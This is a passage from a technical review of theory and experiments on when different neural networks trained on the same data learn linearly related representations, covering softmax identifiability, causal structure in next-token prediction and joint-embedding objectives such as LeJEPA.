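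The proof requires $m$ linearly independent token differences, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. A vocabulary of $K$ tokens can satisfy it only if $K \geq m + 1$. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and around 50,000 tokens, so its vocabulary is large enough. An image classifier with 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 classes cannot satisfy the condition, because 1,000 classes give at most 999 independent differences.

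Even with enough tokens, the token vectors may not point in enough directions. Roeder and colleagues argue that random initialization makes exact linear dependence practically impossible. But the vectors can still lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace. In that case, a small difference in probabilities can correspond to a large difference in representations.

Diversity fails, for example, when a model has three dimensions but its token differences all lie in a horizontal plane. The vertical coordinate of $f(x)$ then does not affect any log-ratio. This coordinate can be zero in one model and the square of a block's position in another, while a third model can omit it and use two dimensions. All three give identical probabilities, but no linear map turns the first representation into the second.

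In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) work out what remains determined in such cases. Let $\mathcal F$ be the space spanned by the representations, $\mathcal G$ the space spanned by the token differences, and $\mathcal M$ the projection of $\mathcal G$ onto $\mathcal F$. Only the part of $f(x)$ inside $\mathcal M$ affects the probabilities. They prove that two models give the same probabilities if and only if these parts of their representations are linear images of each other, with a matching relation between the token vectors. This holds even if the models have different numbers of dimensions.

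The dimension of $\mathcal M$, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity, must be the same in both models. It is the rank of the table of log-ratios with a row for each context and a column for each token, so it depends only on the distribution. In the example with the horizontal plane, it is 2.

Applying this to real training also requires assuming that both models have the same vocabulary and reach the true distribution of text. They cannot reach it if some sequences never occur, because a softmax gives every sequence a positive probability. A fixed number of dimensions may also be too small to represent the true table of log-ratios.

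### Which linear properties equivalent models share

Researchers often find that differences between token vectors are parallel. For instance, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" points in roughly the same direction as the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". This could be an accident of one network or a property that every network with the same predictions must have.

Marconato and colleagues show that, within the effective part of the token space, parallelism is equivalent to a statement about probabilities. The two differences are parallel there exactly when, for some nonzero constant $\beta$ and every context $s$,

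$$\log \frac{p(\text{easy} \mid s)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid s)} = \beta \, \log \frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid s)}.$$

If this holds in one model, it therefore holds in every model with the same probabilities. Outside the effective part, vectors can be parallel in one such model and not in another.

They also study questions appended to a text. Let $s$ be a sentence and $q$ the question "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the question linearly if, in the directions that matter for the answer, the representation of $s$ followed by $q$ is a linear function of the representation of $s$ alone, up to a constant shift:

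$$f(s\,q) = A_q f(s) + a_q .$$

A linear probe on $f(s)$ can then predict the model's answer before anyone asks the question. If the directions involved lie in the effective parts, either all models with the same probabilities have this property or none do.

This makes a successful probe more informative, since the result holds for every equivalent model. But the probe predicts the answer the model would give, which may be false. The theorem also does not explain why linear properties arise. It would apply equally to parallel differences between random strings.

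Real models appear to be more regular than the theorem requires. Researchers often find parallel directions by plotting the few directions in which the vectors vary most. Large distortions in the parts of the vectors that don't affect the probabilities would dominate these plots, so Marconato and colleagues infer that such distortions are small in the models people have examined. They suggest that either the diversity condition happens to hold, or the architecture and training algorithm favour a subset of the equivalent models, which would be an inductive bias beyond what the loss determines.

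### Nearly equal probabilities

Real models never assign exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that when two models' probabilities are nearly equal, the relation between their representations need not be nearly linear.

This is because the derivation uses log-ratios, which can be large even between very improbable tokens. Suppose two classifiers both assign "cat" a probability of 0.999 for the same image. The first gives "dog" 0.0009 and "truck" 0.0001, and the second swaps these two values. The KL divergence for this image is only about 0.002, but the log-ratio of "dog" to "truck" is 2.2 in the first classifier and −2.2 in the second.

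Nielsen and colleagues generalize this. They give the token vectors different angles but the same length $\rho$, and give each input a representation closer in angle to its correct label's vector than to any other. In a second model, they rearrange the labels and their groups of inputs. As $\rho$ grows, both models become more confident and the improbable labels matter less, so the KL divergence between the models approaches zero while their representations remain just as different.

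| Length $\rho$ of token vectors | KL divergence | Mean CCA score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

By the same argument, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the minimum cross-entropy on a dataset with one label per input and still have representations that are far from linearly related.

Something similar happened with image classifiers trained on ten classes with two-dimensional representations. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the CCA score between their representations was only 0.55. The experiment shows that models with similar performance can have different representations. It doesn't show this for models with nearly equal probabilities, because the KL divergence between these two was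 about 1.1, which is not small. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also makes the arrangement of neighbours unusually important.

Models with close predictions do have similar representations if we measure closeness differently. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much the differences between rescaled log-probabilities vary, so that improbable labels also count. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2m\epsilon$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. Since that measure cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2m)$, or about 0.00065 for 768 dimensions. The bound was uninformative for the image classifiers. Cross-entropy training also does little to reduce this distance once a model predicts the probable tokens accurately.

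Still, networks may do better than the worst case. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with layers between 16 and 256 units wide on a synthetic task, and found that wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar representations. This agrees with the trends that Roeder and colleagues saw, and again suggests an inductive bias, since the cross-entropy alone does not require the trend. Experiments at larger scale are needed to test whether it continues in large, separately trained models.

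For earlier layers, one can replace the linear last step with a weaker condition. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, assume that separate training runs give the same outputs, and that the layers after the one of interest change nearby distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$ in either direction. The earlier representations then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

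$$c\,\Delta\,\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ are constants that do not depend on the network. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, $L = 0$ and the error vanishes. At $L = 0.01$ the square root is already 0.14, so small distortions matter. The condition is difficult to check in a trained network, though some common regularisation methods push networks towards it.

### Agreement with each other and with the world

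These results all compare one learned representation with another, not with the latent variables $z$, so all the models could have matching representations that distort the world in the same way. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between training runs statistical identifiability, and agreement with the variables that generated the data structural identifiability. Only structural identifiability would establish a world model in the sense used so far.

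Under the diversity condition, the softmax derivation gives $f(x) = (U^\top)^{-1}\ell(x)$, so the representation is a linear function of the log-ratios. The representation is therefore linear in $z$, up to a constant shift, exactly when the log-ratios are, which the diversity condition alone does not guarantee.

Suppose a model sees the table and predicts whether an annotator will write "left" or "right". The red block's position $z_1$ runs from 0 to 1, and the annotator writes "right" with probability $z_1$. The log-ratio of "right" to "left" is

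$$\log \frac{z_1}{1 - z_1},$$

which is 0 at position 0.5, 1.10 at 0.75 and 4.60 at 0.99. Every perfect model with a one-dimensional representation stores this quantity, apart from a change of scale. The models agree completely, but all of them stretch the table near its edges. Position 0.75 is roughly halfway between the other two, yet its representation is much closer to that of 0.5.

If the annotator instead writes "right" with probability $1/(1 + e^{-10(z_1 - 0.5)})$, the log-ratio is $10(z_1 - 0.5)$ and the representation is linear in the position. Only the process that produces the words has changed, not the network or the loss, so a guarantee of linear identifiability needs an assumption about that process.

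### Classes that form clusters

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, provide one such assumption for classification. It has the following parts:

- The latent variables $z$ lie on the surface of a sphere. Each class $c$ has a central point $v_c$ on that surface, and there are enough classes, spread widely enough, to cover all directions.
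- Within a class, $z$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere with density proportional to $e^{\kappa\, v_c^\top z}$. A larger $\kappa$ packs the examples more tightly around the centre.
- The generating function $g$ is invertible.

They prove that if a continuous encoder and a linear classifier reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, then $h(z) = f(g(z))$ is linear. For equally common classes, one can see why from Bayes' rule. The probability of class $c$ given $z$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa\, v_c^\top z}$, so

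$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c_0 \mid x)} = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c_0})^\top z .$$

The log-ratios are linear in $z$, and the softmax derivation does the rest.

The labels don't need to be meaningful. The paper proves a version of the result for DIET, a method that gives each training example its own label and trains the network to recognise altered copies of it. Examples from the same underlying class end up with the same label vector, and the representation is again linear in $z$. If training also fixes the length of the label vectors, only a rotation or reflection and an overall scale remain undetermined.

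In simulations with 1,000 training examples, 100 classes and five latent variables, ordinary classification recovered the latent variables with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The $R^2$ fell to 0.972 with ten latent variables, 0.821 with twenty, and 0.655 with five but much tighter clusters ($\kappa = 50$ instead of 10). All of these settings met the assumptions, so the lower scores come from limited data or imperfect training. Replacing the von Mises–Fisher distribution with a Gaussian barely changed the $R^2$ (0.996), but a Laplace distribution reduced it to 0.854.

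Reizinger and colleagues then trained classifiers on image datasets with known factors. On simulated scenes of 3D shapes, linear predictions of an object's size had a correlation with its true size of 0.21 when made from raw pixels and 0.99 when made from a convolutional network trained only to classify. On real images from the MPI 3D dataset, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.83 for horizontal position and from 0.44 to 0.71 for vertical position. So training a network only to classify objects also makes their size and position easier to predict linearly, though the predictions are imperfect.

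They also tested two networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Linear decoders recovered most of the human-annotated properties, such as shape and texture, significantly better than chance. They also recovered some properties, such as brightness, from untrained networks. Decoding worked slightly better in the network with 2,048 dimensions than in the one with 768. But 1,000 classes are too few to satisfy the diversity condition in 2,048 dimensions, so the softmax theorem cannot explain why decoding worked in the larger network.

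Next-token prediction uses the same loss, with contexts as inputs and tokens as classes, but the cluster assumption seems much less plausible there. A token such as "the" can occur in very different situations, so the states that lead to it are unlikely to form a single cluster.

### Discrete concepts behind text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, propose an assumption designed for language. Instead of positions on a sphere, their latent variables are discrete concepts, such as topic, sentiment or gender, and these may influence each other in any way. Let $c$ be a full combination of concept values. It produces both the context $x$ and the next token $y$:

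$$p(x, y) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\, p(y \mid c)\, p(c).$$

Once the concepts are known, the context provides no further information about the next token. Anything that links the context to the next token must therefore count as a concept, including an open quotation mark that has to be closed. The function that generates text from concepts need not be invertible, so different combinations of concepts can produce the same text. This is more realistic than assuming that every sentence determines exactly which concepts produced it.

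Since the network cannot always recover $c$, the theorem concerns the posterior $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of each combination given the text so far. Bayes' rule gives, for any possible $c$,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid c) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, y).$$

Averaging over $c$ with weights $p(c \mid y)$ leaves the left side unchanged. The first term on the right becomes a constant for each token, the second a weighted sum of log-posteriors, and the third a remainder. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token and applying the softmax derivation gives

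$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c \mid x)]_c + b,$$

where the bracket lists the log-posteriors of all combinations. The matrix is $A = (U^\top)^{-1} L$, and each entry of $L$ is the difference between a combination's probability given one token and its probability given the reference token.

Besides diversity, the approximation needs a small remainder, for which Liu and colleagues require three conditions. First, the concepts must be recoverable from the context and next token together, with an error probability $\epsilon$ that approaches zero. Second, for a given context, changing the next token must barely change the log-posterior. Third, the differences between the distributions of concepts given different single tokens must shrink to zero faster than $1/|\log \epsilon|$.

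The last requirement creates a difficulty because the differences that have to shrink are also the entries of $L$. The useful part of the representation may therefore shrink along with the remainder. The theorem, as stated, bounds the remainder but not its size relative to the useful part.

The result is also weaker than linear identifiability. Twenty binary concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while a representation may have a few thousand dimensions. In that case, the matrix $A$ cannot be invertible, and some information about the posterior is lost. Still, it is natural for a world model to contain a posterior when the text does not determine the state, because a posterior represents the uncertainty.

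The theorem could explain why concepts often appear as directions. For example, replacing "man" with "woman" in a text changes only the gender, as does replacing "king" with "queen". Both replacements change most of the log-posteriors in the same way, so they change the representations by similar vectors. If $A$ preserves these changes, a linear classifier can detect them.

In simulations, Liu and colleagues generated binary concepts from random causal graphs, converted them to binary observations, and trained a network to predict a hidden part of the observations from the rest. Linear classification of the concepts became more accurate as they added observed variables, which made the concepts easier to infer. Linear classification also worked for graphs with different numbers of connections.

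The true concepts behind real text are unknown, so for language models the paper tests a consequence of the theorem. It takes 27 pairs of words or phrases that differ in a single binary concept, computes the difference between the representations in each pair, and trains a linear classifier for each concept. The theorem implies that each classifier should align with the difference for its own concept and not with the others. This was roughly true for Pythia and Llama-2 models, and the paper reports matching results for Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

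But other explanations would also make this pattern likely. A classifier that separates two sets of points will usually align with the difference between them. Unrelated directions in a large space are also nearly perpendicular. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 0.016. The experiment supports the view that language models encode these concepts in separate linear directions, but it does not test whether the representation contains log-posteriors.

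A linear representation also does not provide each concept separately. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoders, networks meant to split a representation into separate features without labels, on Pythia models. They then matched each of the 27 concepts with its best feature. The average correlations were all below 0.8, where 1 would mean perfect recovery.

### Does attention contain a causal structure?

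The theorems above concern the last layer and do not cover causes. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Yehezkel Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) derives a causal interpretation of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The paper proposes using a trained GPT model, without further training, to infer a causal structure over the tokens of a sequence. A confidence score indicates how clearly the attention pattern encodes such a structure.

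They tested this on Othello and chess. The models learned from real games, in which players were trying to win, and then had to continue sequences of random legal moves, which differ greatly from the training data. The models were more likely to continue with a legal move when the confidence score was high. When the models produced illegal moves, they also failed to capture a causal structure.

This is evidence that the attention pattern is related to following the rules in unfamiliar positions. But the association between confidence and legality does not establish that the structure is the true one, because random games that happen to resemble real ones might produce both clearer attention patterns and more legal moves. The structure also links moves in a sequence, whereas a world model of chess must represent the positions of the pieces. And unlike the softmax theorem, the result does not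 imply that another model with the same predictions would have the same structure.

More generally, next-token prediction may not find causes by itself. If the red block drags the blue one, but each training sequence gives the blue block's position first, the loss rewards the model for predicting the cause from its effect.

*CausalNTP* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that putting causes first in the training sequences is not enough to make ordinary next-token prediction learn causal predictors, because training on either order hurts when the order changes at inference. It proposes an additional objective that trains the model's predictions on sequences in non-causal order to match those it makes when the same information arrives in causal order. The function with the smallest possible circuit that meets this objective uses only the direct causes of each variable. But the method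 requires knowing a causal order in advance, and training must find the smallest circuit.

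## What do contrastive, joint-embedding and masked objectives determine?

In next-token prediction, linear recovery of the world's state depends on how words relate to that state. Other objectives train not on words but on pairs of observations, such as neighbouring video frames, and what they determine about the state depends on how it changes between the two observations.

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) gave an early guarantee of this kind. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt et al., 2026) summarises the guarantee's condition as a match between the similarity score in the loss and the distribution of one state given its partner. Suppose, for example, that states are spread evenly over a sphere, and that the partner $z^+$ of a state $z$ has density proportional to $e^{\kappa z^\top z^+}$. With many unrelated observations, the best score for a pair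 of observations $(x, x^+)$ is the log of how much more likely $x^+$ is as a partner of $x$ than as a random observation. In this example, that log equals $\kappa z^\top z^+$ up to a constant. If the encoder outputs vectors of length 1 and the temperature is $1/\kappa$, minimising the loss requires $f(x)^\top f(x^+) = z^\top z^+$ for every pair. Only rotations and reflections of the sphere preserve all these inner products, so the encoder recovers the state up to an orthogonal map.

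Joint-embedding methods had no comparable theorem until Klindt and colleagues proved one for LeJEPA.

### The world that the theorem assumes

Klindt and colleagues make three general assumptions about the latent variables:

- Independence: the latent variables are independent, and the next value of each one depends only on its own current value.
- Stationarity: both members of a pair have the same distribution, $p(z) = p(z')$.
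- Additive noise: $z'_i = m_i(z_i) + \eta_i$, where the noise $\eta_i$ does not depend on $z_i$.

Two blocks that can collide violate the first assumption. A block that moves more erratically on a slippery part of the table violates the third.

The main theorem needs a narrower world, in which $z$ is a standard Gaussian and every latent variable follows the same linear rule:

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

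$\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. At $\rho = 0.9$, a block one unit from its average position in the first view is on average 0.9 units from it in the second, with a standard deviation of about 0.44.

LeJEPA trains the encoder to bring the two representations close together while keeping their distribution Gaussian. In terms of $h(z) = f(g(z))$, the idealised problem is

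$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\,\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

In practice the constraint is a penalty called SIGReg, which compares random one-dimensional projections of the representations with a Gaussian.

If the encoder has as many output dimensions as there are latent variables, $N$, the loss cannot fall below $2(1-\rho)N$. It reaches this value exactly when $h(z) = Qz$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$. Such an encoder also recovers the transition rule, because $Qz'$ depends on $Qz$ in the same way as $z'$ depends on $z$. The theorem does not require $h$ to be continuous.

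### Why a nonlinear map has a higher loss

Each coordinate of $h(z)$ has variance 1, so the average squared difference between its values in the two views is 2 minus twice their correlation. Minimising the loss therefore finds the functions of the state whose values are most correlated between the two views.

For a Gaussian variable, the convenient building blocks are the Hermite polynomials. The first three, scaled to variance 1, are

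$$z, \qquad \frac{z^2 - 1}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \frac{z^3 - 3z}{\sqrt 6}.$$

They are uncorrelated with each other, and any function of $z$ with finite variance is a sum of such polynomials and a constant. The transition affects each degree separately. For degree 2, averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}[z'^2 - 1 \mid z] = \rho^2 z^2 + (1 - \rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2 (z^2 - 1).$$

In general, a component of degree $d$ has correlation $\rho^d$ between views. If a share $w_d$ of a coordinate's variance comes from degree $d$, the coordinate's correlation is

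$$w_1 \rho + w_2 \rho^2 + w_3 \rho^3 + \dots \;\le\; \rho,$$

with equality only if all the variance is linear.

Take one latent variable, $\rho = 0.9$, and a map with 80% linear and 20% quadratic variance:

$$h(z) = \sqrt{0.8}\, z + \sqrt{0.2}\, \frac{z^2 - 1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

This map's correlation is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.882$, so its loss is $2 - 2 \times 0.882 = 0.236$, compared with a minimum of 0.2. The map reverses direction at $z = -1.41$, so $z = -1$ and $z = -1.83$ have the same representation.

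The output of this map has mean 0 and variance 1 but isn't Gaussian, so it breaks the constraint in the theorem above. A further theorem covers such cases. Let $\delta$ be the excess of the loss over $2(1-\rho)$ times the total variance of the representation, and $\varepsilon$ the distance between its covariance matrix and the identity. Then some orthogonal $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z) - Qz\|^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

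In the example $\delta = 0.036$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, so $D = 0.2$ and the bound is 0.24. The true error is $(1 - \sqrt{0.8})^2 + 0.2$, or about 0.21. The bound is close here, but it depends heavily on how similar the two views are. The factor multiplying $\delta$ is 5.6 at $\rho = 0.9$ and about 50 at $\rho = 0.99$, so when the views are almost identical, the distortion can be large even if the excess loss is small.

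The same calculation rules out the spiral, which a perfect fit to single images could not. The spiral leaves the Gaussian unchanged, so SIGReg cannot penalise it. But only about 1% of its variance is linear, so in two dimensions at $\rho = 0.9$ its alignment loss is at least 0.75, compared with 0.4 for a rotation.

### Equal speeds and a linear transition

The theorem requires every latent variable to have the same $\rho$, or nearly so. Suppose the red block's position has correlation 0.99 between frames and the blue block's has 0.95. The square of the red position, suitably centred, has correlation $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$, higher than the blue position's. An encoder with two coordinates therefore does best by storing the red position twice, once directly and once squared, and leaving out the blue one. Klindt and colleagues saw this substitution when they trained encoders on variables with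 different speeds. The encoder avoids it only if the fastest variable's correlation exceeds the square of the slowest variable's.

Differences in how fast the variables change can also help recover them. Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott showed in 2014 that a method can extract the slowest variable, remove every function of it, and repeat, recovering the variables one by one. But errors accumulate with each step, and the method has been practical for only about six variables.

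The three general assumptions do not imply a linear transition, even for Gaussian latent variables, so linearity must be assumed separately. For example, let $m(z) = \rho z$ when $z$ is more than 1 from the average, and $m(z) = -\rho z$ otherwise, so that a block near the middle jumps to the other side at each step. The distribution remains Gaussian. At $\rho = 0.9$, the position now has a correlation of only 0.54 between views, while the quadratic function $(z^2-1)/\sqrt 2$ still has 0.81. Klindt and colleagues reply that such jumps cannot occur over short intervals in a process that moves continuously with constant noise. If such a process has a Gaussian distribution, its transition must be linear.

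### Why other distributions lose the guarantee

The converse theorem concerns encoders whose output is only whitened, meaning that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If every whitened encoder that minimises the loss is linear, and the world satisfies the three general assumptions, the latent variables must be Gaussian.

To see why, consider one variable with density $p$ that moves in tiny steps with constant noise strength $K$. The average rate of change of a function $\varphi(z)$ is

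$$\mathcal{D}\varphi = K\varphi'' + K (\log p)'\, \varphi'.$$

The encoder picks the function that decays most slowly while keeping its shape, so that $\mathcal{D}\varphi = -\lambda\varphi$ with the smallest positive $\lambda$. For the encoder to return $z$ itself, $\varphi(z) = z$ must satisfy this equation. Then $\varphi' = 1$ and $\varphi'' = 0$, which leaves

$$K(\log p)'(z) = -\lambda z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log p(z) = -\frac{\lambda}{2K} z^2 + \text{constant}.$$

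That distribution is Gaussian. For other distributions, the slowest function is still monotonic, so it preserves the order of the positions but distorts the distances between them.

The distortion can be mild. If a block diffuses between walls at 0 and 1 and spends equal time everywhere, the slowest function of its position $z$ is $\cos(\pi z)$. Moving the block from 0 to 0.1 changes the representation by 0.05, while moving it from 0.4 to 0.5 changes it by 0.31. Linear identifiability fails, but a linear probe would reach an $R^2$ of 0.986. So although the converse shows that exact recovery is special to Gaussians, other distributions can still come close.

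The result also depends on what the regulariser enforces. Klindt and colleagues give a second proof that works for any distribution, assuming very small steps and smooth invertible maps. If $h(z)$ must have exactly the distribution of $z$, the best $h$ is a rotation, reflection or shift that leaves this distribution unchanged. For independent variables with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, only reorderings and sign changes qualify. Each variable would then be recovered separately, which is a stronger result than in the Gaussian case. But building such a regulariser requires knowing the distribution of the latent variables in advance.

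### Planning with a rotated state

Planning in a rotated representation works because a rotation changes neither the probability of a sequence of states nor any cost that doesn't depend on direction. Suppose the robot must arrange the blocks to match a goal image. It encodes the goal as $Qz^*$ and looks for actions that bring $Qz$ close to $Qz^*$. Since $\|Qz - Qz^*\| = \|z - z^*\|$, every sequence of actions has the same expected cost as it would with the true positions.

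A standard controller likewise chooses the same action from the representation $Qz$ as from the true state $z$. If its best action in the true state is $-Kz$ for some matrix $K$, the controller computed from the representation multiplies $Qz$ by $-KQ^\top$, which gives $-Kz$ again.

The theorem assumes that the effects of actions are known. Another model must learn them, and Klindt and colleagues do not prove that it will.

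### Recovery in simulations and on a simulated arm

In the synthetic tests, a random nonlinear network generated observations from Gaussian latent variables. The encoder had the architecture of that network's exact inverse but had to learn the weights. It recovered the latent variables with an $R^2$ above 0.999 for every size from 2 to 2,048 variables. At 4,096, the $R^2$ fell to 0.66 with a batch size of 256, but rose to 0.9994 with a batch size of 1,024. VICReg, an older method that constrains only the covariance, did equally well up to 2,048. InfoNCE reached only 0.57 to 0.73 from 64 dimensions upwards, which the researchers attribute to not adjusting the width of its similarity function to the dimension.

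The matched encoder removes one possible cause of failure because it guarantees that a suitable inverse is available. That isn't guaranteed with a real camera. Even without a matched encoder, an ordinary network reached an $R^2$ of 0.987 with eight latent variables.

Reacher, the simulated arm mentioned earlier, is a harder test because the encoder sees $64 \times 64$ images. In one condition, the researchers drew the two joint angles from a Gaussian and moved them by the linear rule. In the other, they took the angles from 10,000 episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm. They measured how well the representation linearly predicts the angles and how well the angles linearly predict the representation, since a representation can contain other things besides the angles.

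| Training pairs | Angles from representation | Representation from angles |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\rho = 0.30$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian, $\rho = 0.99$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Controller, 1 frame apart | 0.71 and −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Controller, 8 frames apart | 0.80 and 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Controller, 64 frames apart | 0.55 and 0.77 | 0.44 |

In the controller rows, the middle column lists the shoulder first and the wrist second. Klindt and colleagues say that total $R^2$ never exceeds 0.5 in these runs, which is true of the last column. The usual linear probe, in the middle column, did considerably better at eight frames. Neighbouring frames, with correlations of 0.999 or more, were probably too similar to be informative.

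The researchers present the gap as support for the converse theorem, but the controller's data violates several assumptions at once. The wrist tends to be in one of two positions, the joints move at different speeds, and the shoulder sometimes turns past a full circle, so different recorded angles give the same image. All encoders were also tested on images of Gaussian-distributed poses, which differed from the training images for encoders trained on the controller's data. The experiment shows that the way an agent explores can spoil recovery even when the body and camera stay the same. It doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the non-Gaussian distribution.

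A cleaner test, in two dimensions, varied only the shape of the distribution, from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform. For all three objectives, recovery was best when the distribution was Gaussian, as the theorem predicts. SIGReg and InfoNCE remained accurate over a wider range of heavy-tailed shapes than VICReg did.

To plan a path between two images, the researchers drew a straight line between their representations, found the stored image nearest to each point on the line, and measured the length of the resulting path in joint angles. Over 30 pairs, the Gaussian-trained encoder's paths were statistically indistinguishable in length from those planned with the true angles, while the encoder trained on the controller's data gave longer paths. No controller had to carry out the plans, so this tests only the geometry of the representation.

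### The wrong number of dimensions, predictors and photographs

The theorem assumes that the encoder has exactly $N$ output dimensions, but nobody knows $N$ for real images. With eight latent variables and four outputs, $R^2$ was 0.49. The encoder kept four dimensions of the state almost intact and discarded the rest, instead of compressing all eight. With sixteen outputs, $R^2$ was 0.989 and the extra dimensions stayed nearly empty, but for the spiral they filled up with nonlinear functions of the state. Spare dimensions can therefore harm a planner that uses distances.

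These tests suggest a way to find $N$ without labels. From the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal directions of the representation, one computes

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which counts the directions that carry an equal share of the variance. In both settings this number matched the number of outputs up to $N$ and fell below it beyond. Two synthetic cases are little evidence that the method would work on photographs.

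Adding a predictor to LeJEPA barely changed recovery, with an $R^2$ of 0.989 without it, 0.987 with a linear predictor and 0.988 with a small neural network. There is no proof of recovery with either predictor. Since a flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted representation, the good result with the neural network must come from training, not from the objective alone.

For natural images, the researchers trained linear probes on ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet photographs with features such as pose, colour and background. They averaged the accuracy over the nine features with more than 1,000 balanced examples, where guessing would score 0.5.

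| Encoder | Training images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | ImageNet-1k | 0.677 |
| iBOT | ImageNet-1k | 0.628 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1k | 0.589 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 0.656 |
| DINOv3 | 1,689 million | 0.645 |
| Untrained network | none | 0.545 |
| Raw pixels | none | 0.533 |

LeJEPA was the most accurate on eight of the nine features. Its margin is hard to interpret because the 64 dimensions used by each probe were chosen differently for LeJEPA than for the other encoders. For LeJEPA they were the outputs that the loss acts on, while for the others they were the 64 main directions of a 768-dimensional representation, which may have left out useful information. The absolute scores are also modest, at 0.605 for pose and 0.594 for background. The comparison cannot test the theorem, because nobody knows the true latent variables of a photograph.

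### Are real latent variables Gaussian?

Klindt and colleagues say that observations alone cannot show whether the latent variables are Gaussian, and that the opposite assumption in classical ICA is no easier to verify. They give two reasons to expect Gaussian variables. A Gaussian assumes the least structure for a given mean and covariance, and variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. They describe these as arguments rather than evidence. They add that their bound for imperfect training does not need these arguments, but this is hard to accept, since the bound also assumes Gaussian latent variables.

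The 1999 construction turns any continuous latent variables into independent Gaussians. The assumption that the latent variables are Gaussian therefore can't be tested unless one also specifies how they change.

The two assumptions together can be refuted. The most predictable functions have the same correlations between frames whatever the camera, because an invertible $g$ only changes how we write those functions. In the Gaussian world with one latent variable, these correlations must be $\rho$, $\rho^2$, $\rho^3$ and so on. For the block that diffuses between two walls, they are $\rho$, $\rho^4$, $\rho^9$ and so on. If the first is 0.9, the second should be 0.81 in the Gaussian world and about 0.66 between walls. Matching the Gaussian pattern would not prove that the Gaussian coordinates are the ones a person would call positions, and estimating many such correlations from high-dimensional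 video would be difficult.

The independence assumption is less of a problem if the state variables are jointly Gaussian, since such variables are linear mixtures of independent ones. If those independent variables all follow the rule with the same $\rho$, the encoder still recovers the state up to a linear map, though no longer up to a rotation. But no linear map can make the positions of blocks independent if the blocks cannot pass through each other. Klindt and colleagues leave dependent latent variables as an open question.

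An objective with a Gaussian regulariser is arguably still generic, because it needs no labels or list of variables and so scales like the others. The proof requires only whitening, which explains why VICReg matched SIGReg on Gaussian data. The regulariser therefore adds little information about the particular world being modelled.

The theorem's data requirement is the hardest to meet. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk with equal steps in every direction. A robot could approximate this by moving its own joints, but internet videos record what people chose to do and film. The theorem therefore shows that a generic objective can identify the state of a world that meets its assumptions, but it is doubtful that web data come from such a world.

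### From a rotated state to separate variables

Even when all the assumptions hold, an unknown rotation remains, and no test of the distribution can detect it. Zheng and colleagues instead use information about which parts of the observation each variable affects.

A latent variable's footprint is the set of observed variables it affects. The main assumption, Structural Diversity, is that no two latent variables have the same footprint. Suppose an image has four pixels. The red block affects the two on the left, the blue block affects the two on the right, and a lamp affects all four. That makes $2 + 2 + 4 = 8$ links between latent variables and pixels. If we replace the two block positions with their 45-degree mixtures, each mixture affects all four pixels and the total rises to 12. Mixing the lamp with the red block instead gives 10 links, so the correct coordinates have the fewest links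 of the three.

DSReg searches for the rotation $R$ that minimises this number. If $D(z) = \partial x/\partial z$ is the matrix of derivatives of the observations with respect to the true latent variables, and the encoder gives $Qz$, then the derivatives with respect to the rotated representation $\tilde z = RQz$ are

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial \tilde z} = D(z)\, Q^\top R^\top.$$

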